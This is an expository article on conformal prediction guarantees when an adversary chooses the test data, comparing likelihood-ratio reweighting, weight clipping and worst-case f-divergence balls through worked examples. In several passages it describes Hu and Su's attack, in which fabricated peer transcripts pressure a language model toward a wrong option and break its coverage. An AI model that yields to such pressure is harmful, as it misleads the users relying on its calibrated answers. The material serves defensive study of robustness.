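# Worst-case and reweighting approaches to prediction guarantees when an adversary chooses the test data

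## Prediction sets, coverage and who chooses the test data

Conformal prediction turns a model's prediction into a set of candidate answers, with a guarantee on how often that set contains the true answer. A weather model might give "between 14 and 19 degrees" instead of "17 degrees", and a language model answering a multiple-choice question might give options B and C instead of B alone. Whoever deploys the model (the defender, from here on) picks an error level α, such as 0.1, and the method produces sets that contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is called the coverage. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published an early form of the method in 1998, and split conformal prediction, the version most people now use, followed in 2002.

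The coverage guarantee holds for any model, good or bad, and for any distribution of data, but it needs past data to resemble future data. That condition fails when somebody who benefits from the model's errors chooses what the model sees. The two broad responses are to reweight the old data until they resemble the new, and to require coverage under every distribution, or every move, in some allowed set. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, argue that an adversary who moves after calibration rules out reweighting, because no fixed test distribution remains to weight toward. Whether they are right depends on who chooses the test data, what that person has seen, and when they choose.

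### From scores to prediction sets

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a forthcoming textbook, describe the split procedure in roughly these steps.

1. Train the model on one part of the data and fix a score function s(x, y), a number that says how badly the answer y fits the input x according to the model. Higher is worse. For a numerical answer the score can be the distance between y and the model's prediction; for a multiple-choice question it can be one minus the probability the model gives to option y.
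2. Take n labelled examples that played no part in the training. These are the calibration data. Compute the score of the true answer on each, which gives S₁, …, Sₙ.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new input x, keep every candidate answer y whose score s(x, y) does not exceed the threshold. The answers kept form the prediction set.

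With α = 0.1 and 99 calibration examples, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. With nine examples, it is the largest score. With eight, k is 9 but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite by convention. The prediction set then contains every possible answer, which makes it always right but uninformative.

The n + 1 in step 3 makes the defender aim to cover slightly more than a share 1 − α of the calibration examples, because coverage on those examples is a noisy estimate of coverage on new data. With 99 examples, the rule covers 90 of them, or 90.9%, to secure 90% on the next one. This guarantee holds even when the model is bad, but the prediction sets then grow wide enough to make up for the model's mistakes.

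### The rank argument

A list of random variables is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Exchangeable variables need not be independent. For example, two binary variables that disagree with probability 3/4 are exchangeable if (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally likely.

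Suppose the n calibration examples and the test example are exchangeable. The defender fixed the score function without using any of them, so their scores S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁ are exchangeable too. Sₙ₊₁ is the score of the test input's true answer, which the defender never sees. If no two scores tie, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to n + 1 (largest), so its rank is at most k with probability k/(n + 1).

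The threshold comes from the n calibration scores alone and not from all n + 1, but this makes no difference. If the test score lies above the k-th smallest calibration score, at least k scores lie below it and its rank in the full list is greater than k. If it lies below that score, at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller and its rank is at most k. So the prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the rank is at most k, and for k ≤ n

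coverage = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties can only raise coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). For example, with 100 calibration examples and α = 0.1, coverage is 91/101, or about 90.1%.

This figure averages over the draw of the calibration data, so a particular defender's coverage may be higher or lower. For independent data without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of that coverage. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, it is Beta(90, 10), which has mean 0.90 and a standard deviation of about three percentage points; with 999 examples, the standard deviation is about one point. The figure also averages over all test inputs, which is why statisticians call it marginal coverage. Sets that cover 90% overall may cover far less on some subgroup and more on the rest.

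For independent data, and under a mild condition on the scores, the threshold converges as the calibration set grows to the value below which a share 1 − α of all true-answer scores lie. Working "at population level" means using that limiting value and ignoring sampling noise.

### Three changes that break the guarantee

The rank argument depends on the test score being one more draw from the same source as the calibration scores. Suppose F₀(t) is the share of true-answer scores at or below t at calibration, and F₁(t) is the same share at test time. At population level, the threshold τ satisfies F₀(τ) = 1 − α, and the defender's actual coverage is F₁(τ). Hu and Su express the loss in coverage, F₀(τ) − F₁(τ), as the share of examples whose score rises above the threshold minus the share whose score falls below it. Large changes in scores therefore don't reduce coverage if each score stays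 on the same side of τ, and a change that only moves scores from above τ to below it raises coverage above the target.

Three kinds of change can shift the scores. The most familiar is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays the same. For example, a clinic might calibrate a model on its own patients and then lend it to a clinic whose patients are older. A given scan still means the same thing, but hard scans are more common. If the defender knows how much more or less likely each input has become, they can correct for the shift by weighting each calibration example by that likelihood ratio.

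The relation between input and answer can also change while the inputs stay the same. A pattern of card payments that was innocent last year may now indicate a fraud ring, but the model still gives the same output. An adversary can cause such a change by tampering with labels. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024), which studies algorithms that learn from corrupted data, describes one standard adversary that may alter a fixed share of the labels but none of the inputs. A likelihood ratio computed from inputs then equals 1 everywhere, so it cannot correct for the change.

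In the remaining case, the question and its true answer stay the same, but the model's score for that answer changes. Hu and Su call this a score-mechanism shift. They study language models that receive other models' answers before giving their own. The defender calibrates on a model answering alone, but at test time the same model receives a transcript in which several supposed peers all give the same wrong option. In their example, which uses made-up numbers, the calibrated rule keeps any option with probability at least 0.42. When the model answers alone, it assigns the correct option a probability of 0.55, so the set contains it. After receiving the transcript, the model assigns 0.25 to the correct option and 0.70 to a wrong one, so the set contains only the wrong option.

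Whether this case is a covariate shift depends on what one counts as the input. Hu and Su take the input to be the question, because the defender calibrates on questions and offers a guarantee about questions. If the input also includes the transcript, the same event is a covariate shift, because transcripts that never occurred during calibration have become common. Hu and Su accept this, but they object to reweighting in the larger input space because the attacker can change the transcripts after seeing whatever estimate the defender forms.

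### What the adversary chooses, sees and when

Hu and Su are fairly specific about what their attacker can do. The attacker writes the peers' messages and chooses which questions to attack. The attacker cannot see the model's weights, its raw outputs or the calibration data, but can rank questions by the confidence that the deployed system or an unrelated model reports. The attacker moves last, after the defender has computed and frozen the threshold.

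Blanc and Valiant limit what an adversary may choose by assigning a penalty to turning any data point into any other, with an infinite penalty for forbidden changes, and capping the average penalty per point at 1. If every change has a penalty of 1/η, the adversary can alter at most a share η of the data.

An oblivious adversary fixes all the test data before the defender makes any random choices, while an adaptive adversary chooses test data after seeing the defender's threshold, outputs or past choices. Both terms come up most often in online settings, where the defender sets a new threshold in every round. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) assume an oblivious and possibly malicious adversary who selects the whole stream of inputs and answers. Since the stream need not come from any distribution, coverage there is the share of rounds in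 which the prediction set contains the true answer, and the only randomness is the defender's own. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) instead lets the adversary pick each example based on the defender's earlier decisions.

*Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (2026) defines an oblivious adversary as one whose choices may depend on any public parameters, but not on the predictor's internal randomness or its earlier outputs. Such an adversary can know the defender's entire algorithm. If the defender's threshold follows from public information without any randomness, the adversary can compute it in advance without seeing any of the predictor's outputs.

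An adversary who plans in advance can still be adaptive. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) describe both oblivious and adaptive adversaries as writing down a full plan before the game starts. The plan is a list of loss functions, one per round, and the loss in round t may depend on everything the player has done so far, fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ). The adversary is oblivious if fₜ depends only on the current action xₜ, and adaptive if earlier actions matter too. The defender can use recorded data to work out how another threshold would have done only if the adversary is oblivious, because an adaptive adversary might have responded to that threshold with different data. Arora and colleagues give the extreme case of an adversary who assigns a loss in every later round if the player's first action was a particular one, and no loss otherwise. A player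 who starts with that action can do nothing afterwards to avoid the losses.

### Two objectives

Let Q be a distribution over everything that determines the score of the true answer: the input, the answer and, where it matters, the context in which the model reads the input. Write Cov(τ, Q) for the probability that the score of the true answer is at most τ when the test case comes from Q. A defender who reweights has one such distribution in mind and wants

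Cov(τ, Q) ≥ 1 − α.

A defender who plans for the worst case names an allowed set 𝒬 of distributions and wants

min over all Q in 𝒬 of Cov(τ, Q) ≥ 1 − α.

The left-hand side of this second condition is the worst-case coverage. (Where no member of 𝒬 attains the minimum, read it as the greatest lower bound.)

The single-distribution and worst-case objectives coincide when 𝒬 contains only one distribution. As 𝒬 grows, the threshold and the prediction sets can grow but never shrink. If 𝒬 contains every distribution, the adversary can put all the weight on the cases with the worst scores, and in general only vacuous sets guarantee coverage. The single-distribution objective requires the defender to know Q, or at least how Q differs from the calibration distribution, and an error there can leave coverage short by an unknown amount. The worst-case objective requires the defender to know the limits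 of what can happen. These limits are hard to set because generous ones make the prediction sets less precise all the time, while the guarantee fails under tight ones if the adversary goes beyond them.

The order of moves matters because the threshold is random, depending on which calibration examples the defender happened to draw. An oblivious adversary commits to a Q before seeing the threshold, so the relevant quantity is the minimum over Q of the average coverage. An adaptive adversary picks Q after seeing the threshold, so the relevant quantity is the average of the minimum, which is never higher and can be lower. Blanc and Valiant define their two adversaries by this same difference in order. They prove that when the adversary corrupts the sample an algorithm learns from, the algorithm can neutralise the difference by collecting a polynomially larger sample and running on a random part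 of it. That result does not carry over to an attacker who acts after calibration, because random subsampling works by hiding which points will count, and this attacker already knows the threshold. At population level the gap between the two orders closes because the threshold no longer varies and anyone who knows the clean score distribution can compute it.

### An example with clean and pressured contexts

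A small example with made-up numbers lets us compare the methods on equal terms. A model answers questions in two kinds of context, clean and pressured, and the scores of true answers lie between 0 and 1. In clean contexts, the share of scores up to t is t. In pressured contexts, it is t², which is smaller for every t strictly between 0 and 1, so the model tends to give true answers higher, meaning worse, scores under pressure.

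The defender calibrates on clean contexts with α = 0.1, which promises 90% coverage. At population level, the threshold is the value of t at which the clean share reaches 0.9, which is t = 0.90. If every context at test time is pressured, coverage at that threshold is 0.90² = 0.81.

The pressure acts as if it replaced each clean score with its square root. A true answer with a clean score of 0.85 is inside the set, but under pressure its score rises to about 0.92 and it drops out. The set loses the true answers with clean scores between 0.81 and 0.90, which are nine in every hundred, and no excluded true answers enter it.

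Suppose a share p of contexts is pressured and the pressure falls on questions at random. Coverage at the clean threshold is then (1 − p) × 0.90 + p × 0.81, or 0.90 − 0.09p. A defender who knows p faces a single distribution Q, while one who knows only that p is between 0 and 1 faces an allowed set of all these mixtures. At a threshold of 0.90, the worst-case coverage over that set is 0.81.

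## Reweighting calibration data toward a test distribution

A clinic that knows its next patients will be older can set its threshold for older ones rather than guard against every possible change in its patients. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that coverage only requires a good approximation to the (1 − α)-quantile of the test score, the value that the true answer's score stays at or below with probability 1 − α. Exchangeability is one way to get that value from past data. Reweighting is another if the defender can learn how test inputs will be distributed, because the old examples, counted in the right proportions, reproduce the score distribution of the new ones.

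When reweighting is possible, the prediction sets widen only as much as the actual shift requires, and they shrink if the test inputs turn out to be easier than the calibration inputs. The defender needs only a sample of unlabelled inputs from the test period, and these are usually much cheaper than labels.

### The weighted threshold

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to reweight while keeping the guarantee for small samples. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio of an input x. For a test input x, the defender does the following.

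1. Compute the score Sᵢ and the weight w(Xᵢ) of each calibration example, and the weight w(x) of the test input.
2. Add up all n + 1 weights and divide each by the total. This gives shares pᵢ = w(Xᵢ)/(w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)) for the calibration examples and pₙ₊₁ = w(x)/(w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)) for the test input.
3. Place the share pᵢ at the score Sᵢ and the share pₙ₊₁ at infinity.
4. Take as the threshold the smallest value at which the accumulated share reaches 1 − α.

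If every weight equals 1, each share is 1/(n + 1) and the procedure reduces to the ordinary one. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the shares, so the defender only needs to know the ratio up to a constant factor.

The share at infinity plays the same role as the n + 1 in ordinary split conformal prediction, but it varies with the test input. Inputs that the calibration data represent poorly have large weights and so get higher thresholds. If an input's share exceeds α, the calibration scores' shares add up to less than 1 − α and the prediction set is vacuous. For example, with α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration examples whose weights average 1, any test input with a weight above about 111 gets a vacuous set.

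### Why the weights restore coverage

The rank argument used exchangeability to show that the test score is equally likely to have any rank. Tibshirani and colleagues replace this with a weaker property. They call variables weighted exchangeable if their joint density factorises as

f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁),

where reordering the arguments of g does not change its value. Covariate shift has this form. If p is the density of a calibration example, the test example has density w(x)p(z), and independence makes the joint density p(z₁) × … × p(zₙ₊₁) × w(xₙ₊₁). The product of the p terms is symmetric and serves as g. The first n weight functions equal 1 and the last one is w.

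Suppose the defender sees all n + 1 examples without knowing their order or which one is the test example. Any ordering that puts zᵢ last has density w(xᵢ) times the same value of g, and there are n! such orderings for each i. So the probability that zᵢ is the test example is w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights, which is the share from step 2. Given the examples but not their order, the test score is a draw from the weighted distribution of the n + 1 scores, so it is at or below the (1 − α)-quantile of that distribution with probability at least 1 − α.

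The defender doesn't know the test score and puts infinity in its place. As in the ordinary rank argument, this makes no difference to coverage, because moving a score up to infinity never lowers the quantile and leaves it unchanged if the score was already above it. Averaging over all possible heaps gives

P(the prediction set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

for any model, any score function and any number of calibration examples.

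Without reweighting, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). This limit does not hold with reweighting, because a single calibration example can carry a large share of the total weight, and the weighted threshold may then jump well past the target. Tibshirani and colleagues see no useful upper limit without further conditions on the weights.

### Clean and pressured contexts, reweighted

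In the example with clean and pressured contexts, suppose that 5% of the calibration contexts are pressured and the defender expects 20% at test time. The input includes the context, so a pressured context has weight 0.20/0.05 = 4 and a clean one has weight 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.842.

Without weights, the population-level threshold solves 0.95t + 0.05t² = 0.9, which gives t = 0.904. Coverage at a 20% share is 0.8 × 0.904 + 0.2 × 0.904² = 0.887. Weighting changes the equation to 0.8t + 0.2t² = 0.9, which raises the threshold to 0.915 and restores coverage to 0.900.

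The defender had to learn only one number, the share of pressured contexts. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar case with two hospitals. One hospital wants the other to produce prediction intervals for its patients, but won't disclose a sensitive yes-or-no attribute of each patient. It can share just the proportion of its patients who have the attribute. If the patients' other measurements depend on the attribute in the same way at both hospitals, the proportions at the two hospitals determine every weight.

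Suppose the defender knows only that no context will become more than four times as common in the test data. Each missed case can then count at most four times, so it is safe to calibrate at an error level of α/4. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, describes a rule of this kind as a conservative baseline. In the example, it gives a threshold of 0.976 and coverage of 97%, when the defender wanted only 90%. Reweighting avoids this excess coverage because it uses the ratio itself, not just its maximum.

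### Learning the weights

The likelihood ratio is rarely known, but a classifier can estimate it. The defender labels the calibration inputs 0 and a sample of test inputs 1, then trains the classifier to tell them apart. If p̂(x) is the estimated probability that x is a test input, the odds p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x)) estimate the likelihood ratio up to a constant, which cancels when the weights are normalized.

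Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils, predicting the sound level from five variables such as frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression on a random quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter with a target of 90% coverage, and tested on the remaining half. They also built a shifted test set by resampling that half with probabilities proportional to exp(−x₁ + x₅), which favours low frequencies (x₁) and large values of a thickness variable (x₅).

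| Test inputs | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True likelihood ratio | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Estimated by random forest | 91.0% |

The shift lowered coverage by eight points, and estimated weights restored it as well as the true weights did. Logistic weights also did almost no harm when there was no shift.

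The conditions were favorable, though, because there were only five input variables and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Tibshirani and colleagues also trained the classifier on the same shifted inputs they later used to measure coverage. The random forest, which made no assumption about the form of the shift, sometimes produced much longer intervals. In about 2% of cases it assigned a probability of 1 that an input came from the test set, which implies an infinite weight, so they had to limit its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

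Lei and Candès proved in 2021 that errors in the weights reduce marginal coverage by at most half the average absolute error, taken over the calibration distribution. This bound can be very pessimistic. Suppose the true share of pressured contexts in the example is 30% rather than the 20% the defender expected. The correct weights are 6 and 0.737, half the average error is 0.10, and the bound allows a loss of ten percentage points. Actual coverage is 0.892, a loss of less than one point. Pournaderi explains the gap by showing that an error in the weights matters only to the extent that it changes the weighted distribution of scores. Misjudging how common a type of input is does not reduce coverage if its scores are distributed like those of other inputs. The resulting sharper bound allows a loss of 2.5 points in the example.

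More worryingly, the defender can't detect the error from calibration data alone and needs evidence from the test data. Pournaderi notes that a procedure using only the calibration data and the estimated ratio can't distinguish the true test distribution from the mistaken one, since both are consistent with the same data.

The method has spread despite these limitations. Pournaderi calls it the standard tool for covariate shift, and *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) presents the same weights for estimating treatment effects.

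### What one calibration sample delivers

Like the ordinary guarantee, the coverage theorem holds on average over draws of the calibration data. When samples are large and scores are continuous, coverage falls below the target for about half of the possible calibration samples even without a shift, and weighting makes coverage vary more from sample to sample.

A common rule of thumb measures the damage by an effective sample size,

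n̂ = (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ))² / (w(X₁)² + … + w(Xₙ)²),

which equals n if all the weights are equal and falls as they become more uneven. In the airfoil experiment, coverage varied more across trials with the true weights than it did without any shift. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method with only n̂ calibration points, its coverage varied by almost the same amount. In the example with contexts, 1,000 calibration points include about 50 with weight 4 and 950 with weight 0.842, so they count as about 679.

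The rule of thumb uses only the weights and ignores the scores of the heavily weighted examples. Pressured contexts have high scores as well as large weights, so they cluster around and above the threshold, where they affect it most. A large-sample formula from Pournaderi accounts for this. In the example, it gives a standard deviation of coverage of 1.3 percentage points, the same as about 550 unweighted examples would give.

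In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) showed on four public data sets that weighting makes large departures from the target coverage more frequent. They also bounded the shortfall for a given sample, but the bound grows with the largest likelihood ratio and contains an unknown constant, so a defender can't use it to certify a particular threshold.

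Pournaderi's later paper removes the unknown constant with a short argument. A threshold that covers less than 1 − α − γ of the test population must lie below q, the fixed score at which population coverage reaches 1 − α − γ. The weighted procedure can choose a threshold below q only if calibration scores under q carry at least 1 − α of the weight, although on average they should carry no more than 1 − α − γ. Such an excess is a chance deviation in a single average of independent terms, so textbook inequalities limit its probability.

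The argument also moves the largest likelihood ratio into a minor term. The main terms depend on the mean squared weight and the average ratio over the α share of the test population where the ratio is highest. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and about 1% of the test population. The ratio there is 21, so in a bound based on the maximum, the calibration set is effectively 21 times smaller. With α = 0.05, the average ratio over the 5% of the test population with the highest ratios is only 5.2, and the mean squared weight is 1.2.

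To use the result, the defender raises the target from 1 − α to 1 − α + γ, with γ large enough that coverage is at least 1 − α for, say, 95% of calibration samples. With the 1,000 points of the running example, Pournaderi's formula raises the target to about 94.8%, which moves the population-level threshold from 0.915 to 0.956. This adjustment is large partly because the inequalities are conservative, but some adjustment is unavoidable. Pournaderi proves that for any shift, and any rule that uses one threshold for all inputs, there are score distributions on which coverage misses the target by an amount of order √(Kα(1 − α)/n), where K is the mean squared weight. In simulations with 2,000 calibration points and a 95% target, coverage fell below the target for about half of the calibration samples with the ordinary weighted threshold, and for no more than the permitted 5% with each of the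 certified procedures.

### Clipping large weights

The likelihood ratio can be very large even when the two distributions barely differ. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) gives an example in which calibration inputs are spread evenly over a cube, while a small share of the test inputs is concentrated in a tiny region of it. As the region shrinks, the ratio inside it grows without limit. A few calibration examples from the region can then change the threshold substantially, even if the defender knows the weights exactly. If the defender must estimate the weights, the test sample may contain many points from the region and the calibration sample almost none, which makes the estimate far too high.

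Their remedy is to cap the weights at some level B and then correct for the cap. True weights average exactly 1 over the calibration distribution. Capped weights average less, and the shortfall,

Δ = 1 − E[min(w(X), B)],

limits how much coverage the cap can cost. The defender can estimate Δ from unlabelled calibration inputs and raise the coverage target by that amount plus a margin for sampling error. Wang and Goel apply the cap while fitting the ratio and not afterwards, which keeps extreme estimates from arising at all.

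Capping the weights at B = 1 requires the same correction as ignoring the shift. In another of their examples, calibration inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the ratio is 1/(2√x), whose mean square is infinite. Capping the weights at B leaves a shortfall of 1/(4B), so a defender who ignores the shift has to raise the target by 25 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for one who caps the weights at 10.

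Wang and Goel prove that the corrected method's coverage is at least 1 − α for most calibration samples, and that it exceeds 1 − α by no more than about 2Δ plus a sampling term. Both results assume that the family of ratios the defender fits includes the true ratio. If it does not, coverage may fall below 1 − α by an amount the defender can't estimate.

One test of the method used wildlife camera photographs, with the task of identifying which of 182 species each showed. The shift came from moving to cameras in new places. Over 30 trials with an 80% coverage target, the unweighted method fell significantly short on average. Ordinary weighting and clipped weighting both averaged close to 80%, and coverage varied least with clipping. With loose caps of 40 or 80, though, the clipped method also under-covered significantly.

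The right cap depends on how much data there is. Pournaderi chooses it before seeing any labels, by minimising the total amount added to the target. In the subgroup example, this gives a cap of 5 with 2,000 calibration points, a cap of 10 with 5,000, and no clipping with 20,000.

Clipping removes part of the correction where test inputs most outnumber calibration inputs and compensates by adding coverage everywhere, so marginal coverage can hide poor coverage in those regions. Wang and Goel leave open how to add the extra coverage only where it is needed. In Pournaderi's example, the subgroup is about 1% of the test population, so overall coverage could stay at 95% even if the prediction sets missed every true answer in the subgroup. This matters if an adversary deliberately chooses inputs from that subgroup.

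### Three conditions

Everything so far assumes that the relation between input and answer stays the same, and so does the distribution of scores for a given input. Suppose an attacker keeps pressured contexts at the expected 20% of the test data but writes more persuasive messages, so that the share of true-answer scores up to t in those contexts falls from t² to t³. The weights of 4 and 0.842 are still correct for the two kinds of context, but coverage drops to 0.886. Counting the messages as part of the input makes the assumption hold again, but the calibration data contains none of the new messages.

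Reweighting also requires the calibration data to have mass wherever the test data do. A defender who calibrated only on clean contexts can't reweight toward pressured ones, because there are no pressured scores to weight. A small sample can cause the same problem by chance. If 5% of contexts are pressured, a calibration set of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none.

Finally, the defender must weight toward the distribution that the test data will actually come from. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that in standard covariate shift, the test distribution is fixed in advance and does not depend on which calibration examples the defender draws. The proof uses this assumption to write the joint density as a symmetric product times w(xₙ₊₁). If somebody picks the test distribution after looking at the calibration scores, the last factor also depends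 on those scores and the proof no longer holds. Extensions exist for test inputs that depend on the training data in a known way.

This condition can hold even when an adversary chooses the test data. If a spammer settles on a mix of messages before calibration and keeps to it, the result is an ordinary covariate shift, and a defender with a sample of those messages can weight toward it. If the adversary can still change the mix, the defender may estimate the wrong distribution, if there is one to estimate at all. In the example, when the defender weights for a 20% share and the adversary then pressures every context, coverage is 0.838. That is about two percentage points above the 0.818 obtained without weighting, but still about six points below the target.

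## Worst-case coverage over a set of distributions

To plan for the worst case, a defender only has to bound how far the test distribution could be from the calibration distribution, rather than predict it as reweighting requires. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) shows how to compute a threshold that keeps coverage at 1 − α for every distribution within such a bound, using only calibration data and no test inputs or likelihood ratios.

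A bound on distance can also cover changes that weights cannot correct. Cauchois and colleagues cite the statistician Michael Jordan's argument that covariate shift is no more plausible in practice than other kinds of shift, especially when unrecorded factors influence the data. With a bound, the defender doesn't have to know which kind of shift will occur. In the running example, a defender who calibrated only on clean contexts can still require coverage for every score distribution within some distance of the clean one.

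### Distance between distributions

Cauchois and colleagues measure distance with an f-divergence. Let r be the likelihood ratio between a new distribution P and the calibration distribution P₀, and let f be a convex function with f(1) = 0. The divergence of P from P₀ is the average of f(r) over P₀:

D(P‖P₀) = E₀[f(r)].

If the two distributions are identical, r is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. Choosing f(r) = r ln r gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence. The allowed set is a ball of all distributions whose divergence from P₀ is at most a radius ρ.

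The defender can center this ball on the distribution of scores instead of the distribution of inputs and answers. If two distributions of inputs and answers are within ρ of each other, so are their score distributions, because applying a fixed function to data never increases an f-divergence. The score distributions can also be much closer than the data distributions. Pressured contexts that never occur in the calibration data are at infinite KL divergence from it, yet their scores may fall in the same range as clean scores, with only a small divergence between the two score distributions.

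The score-mechanism shift that Hu and Su describe requires drawing the ball around scores, because that shift leaves the distribution of questions and answers unchanged.

### Why the worst case is an ordinary quantile

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but Cauchois and colleagues reduce the search for the worst one to a comparison of two biased coins.

Fix a threshold t, and let β be the share of calibration scores at or below it. An adversary wants to lower this share to some z < β while staying in the ball. They have to take probability away from the scores up to t and add it to the scores above. The cheapest way is to multiply the probability of every score up to t by the same factor, z/β, and that of every score above t by (1 − z)/(1 − β). Varying the factor within either group would increase the divergence without lowering coverage any further. The cost is therefore

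β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)),

which is the divergence between two Bernoulli variables, one with probability z of success and the other with probability β.

Let g(β) be the smallest z whose cost is at most ρ. This is the worst-case coverage of a threshold that covers a share β of calibration scores. Since g never falls as β rises, the defender looks for the lowest level β* at which g(β*) reaches 1 − α, and uses the β*-quantile of the calibration scores as the threshold. For the χ²-divergence,

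g(β) = β − √(ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if this is negative. With a target of 95% and a radius of 0.01, β* is 0.968, so a defender who wants 95% coverage throughout the ball calibrates as if the target were 96.8%.

The level β* depends only on f, ρ and α, so the defender can find it by binary search before collecting any data and use it with any model and score function. With n calibration scores, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)β*⌉-th smallest, and coverage is at least 1 − α for every test distribution in the ball.

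The coverage guarantee holds even if the adversary chooses the test distribution after seeing the threshold, as long as that distribution is in the ball. Cauchois and colleagues state their theorem for a test score that is independent of the calibration data, but their proof first bounds coverage for a single calibration sample. If the threshold covers a share β of the calibration distribution, coverage is at least g(β) for every test distribution in the ball, regardless of when the adversary picks it. Because g is convex, averaging this bound over calibration samples still gives at least 1 − α.

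### Total variation and the vacuous set

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is the f-divergence with f(r) = ½|r − 1|. Substituting this into the two-coin formula gives

½|z − β| + ½|β − z| = |β − z|,

so the adversary can lower coverage by exactly the radius and no more. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, give the resulting closed form, g(β) = max(0, β − ρ). To keep worst-case coverage at 1 − α, the defender raises the level by the radius and uses the quantile at 1 − α + ρ. With a 90% target and a radius of 0.03, that is the 93% quantile.

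If the radius ρ exceeds α, the required level is above 1 and no threshold can reach it. An adversary can then push the scores of more than a share α of the test cases beyond any finite threshold, so coverage falls below 1 − α. If ρ equals α, the threshold must be at least as high as every score the calibration distribution can produce. That maximum can't be determined from a finite sample, so the rule sets the threshold to infinity. The prediction set is vacuous in both cases. It is also vacuous for ρ below α if the calibration set is too small, because a finite threshold requires α − ρ to be at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.09, the defender needs at least 99 calibration examples.

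With a KL or χ² ball, the level always stays below 1, because making a rare group of scores common requires a large likelihood ratio, and both divergences penalise large ratios heavily. With total variation, moving 1% of the probability gives a distance of 0.01 wherever that probability goes.

### How far away the pressured contexts are

In the running example, clean scores have density 1 and pressured scores have density 2t, so the likelihood ratio between pressured and clean scores is also 2t. The KL divergence is

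∫₀¹ 2t ln(2t) dt = ln 2 − ½ ≈ 0.193.

The event whose probability differs most between clean and pressured contexts is a score of at most ½. Its probability is 0.5 in clean contexts and 0.25 in pressured ones, so the total variation distance is 0.25. The χ²-divergence is the average of (2t − 1)², which is 1/3.

Suppose the defender calibrates on clean contexts with a 90% target and makes each ball just large enough to contain the all-pressured distribution. For KL, the level β* solves

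0.9 ln(0.9/β*) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − β*)) = 0.193,

which gives 0.994. Clean scores are uniform, so the threshold equals the level.

| Allowed set | Radius | Threshold | Clean coverage | Pressured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pressured distribution only | – | 0.949 | 94.9% | 90.0% |
| χ² ball | 0.333 | 0.980 | 98.0% | 96.1% |
| KL ball | 0.193 | 0.994 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Total variation ball | 0.25 | 1 (vacuous) | 100% | 100% |

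The same shift leads to very different prediction sets because each ball also contains other distributions. The worst distribution in the KL ball makes the highest 0.6% of clean scores about 17 times as common, whereas pressure makes no score more than twice as common. The defender therefore ends up with larger prediction sets to protect against a much more concentrated attack than the one they were concerned about. Protecting against all mixtures of clean and pressured contexts requires much smaller sets. The worst mixture is the all-pressured distribution, so a threshold of 0.949 protects against all of them.

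High levels also require more calibration data. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization*, use f-divergence balls to find decisions that satisfy a constraint with a given probability. They note that the method requires at least β*/(1 − β*) calibration examples. This minimum is 168 for the KL ball in the table, compared with nine for ordinary calibration at 90%. Doubling the radius raises it to about 1,200. Even with 1,000 examples, the threshold for the smaller ball is the 996th smallest score, so it depends on a few extreme cases.

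### Small movements and arbitrary replacements

KL and χ² balls exclude any distribution that gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under the calibration distribution, because the likelihood ratio there is infinite. Cauchois and colleagues require f(r)/r to grow without limit, so their theory has the same exclusion and does not cover total variation. The exclusion matters even for distributions of scores. If clean scores never exceeded 0.8 and pressured scores sometimes did, no KL ball of finite radius around the clean distribution would contain the pressured one.

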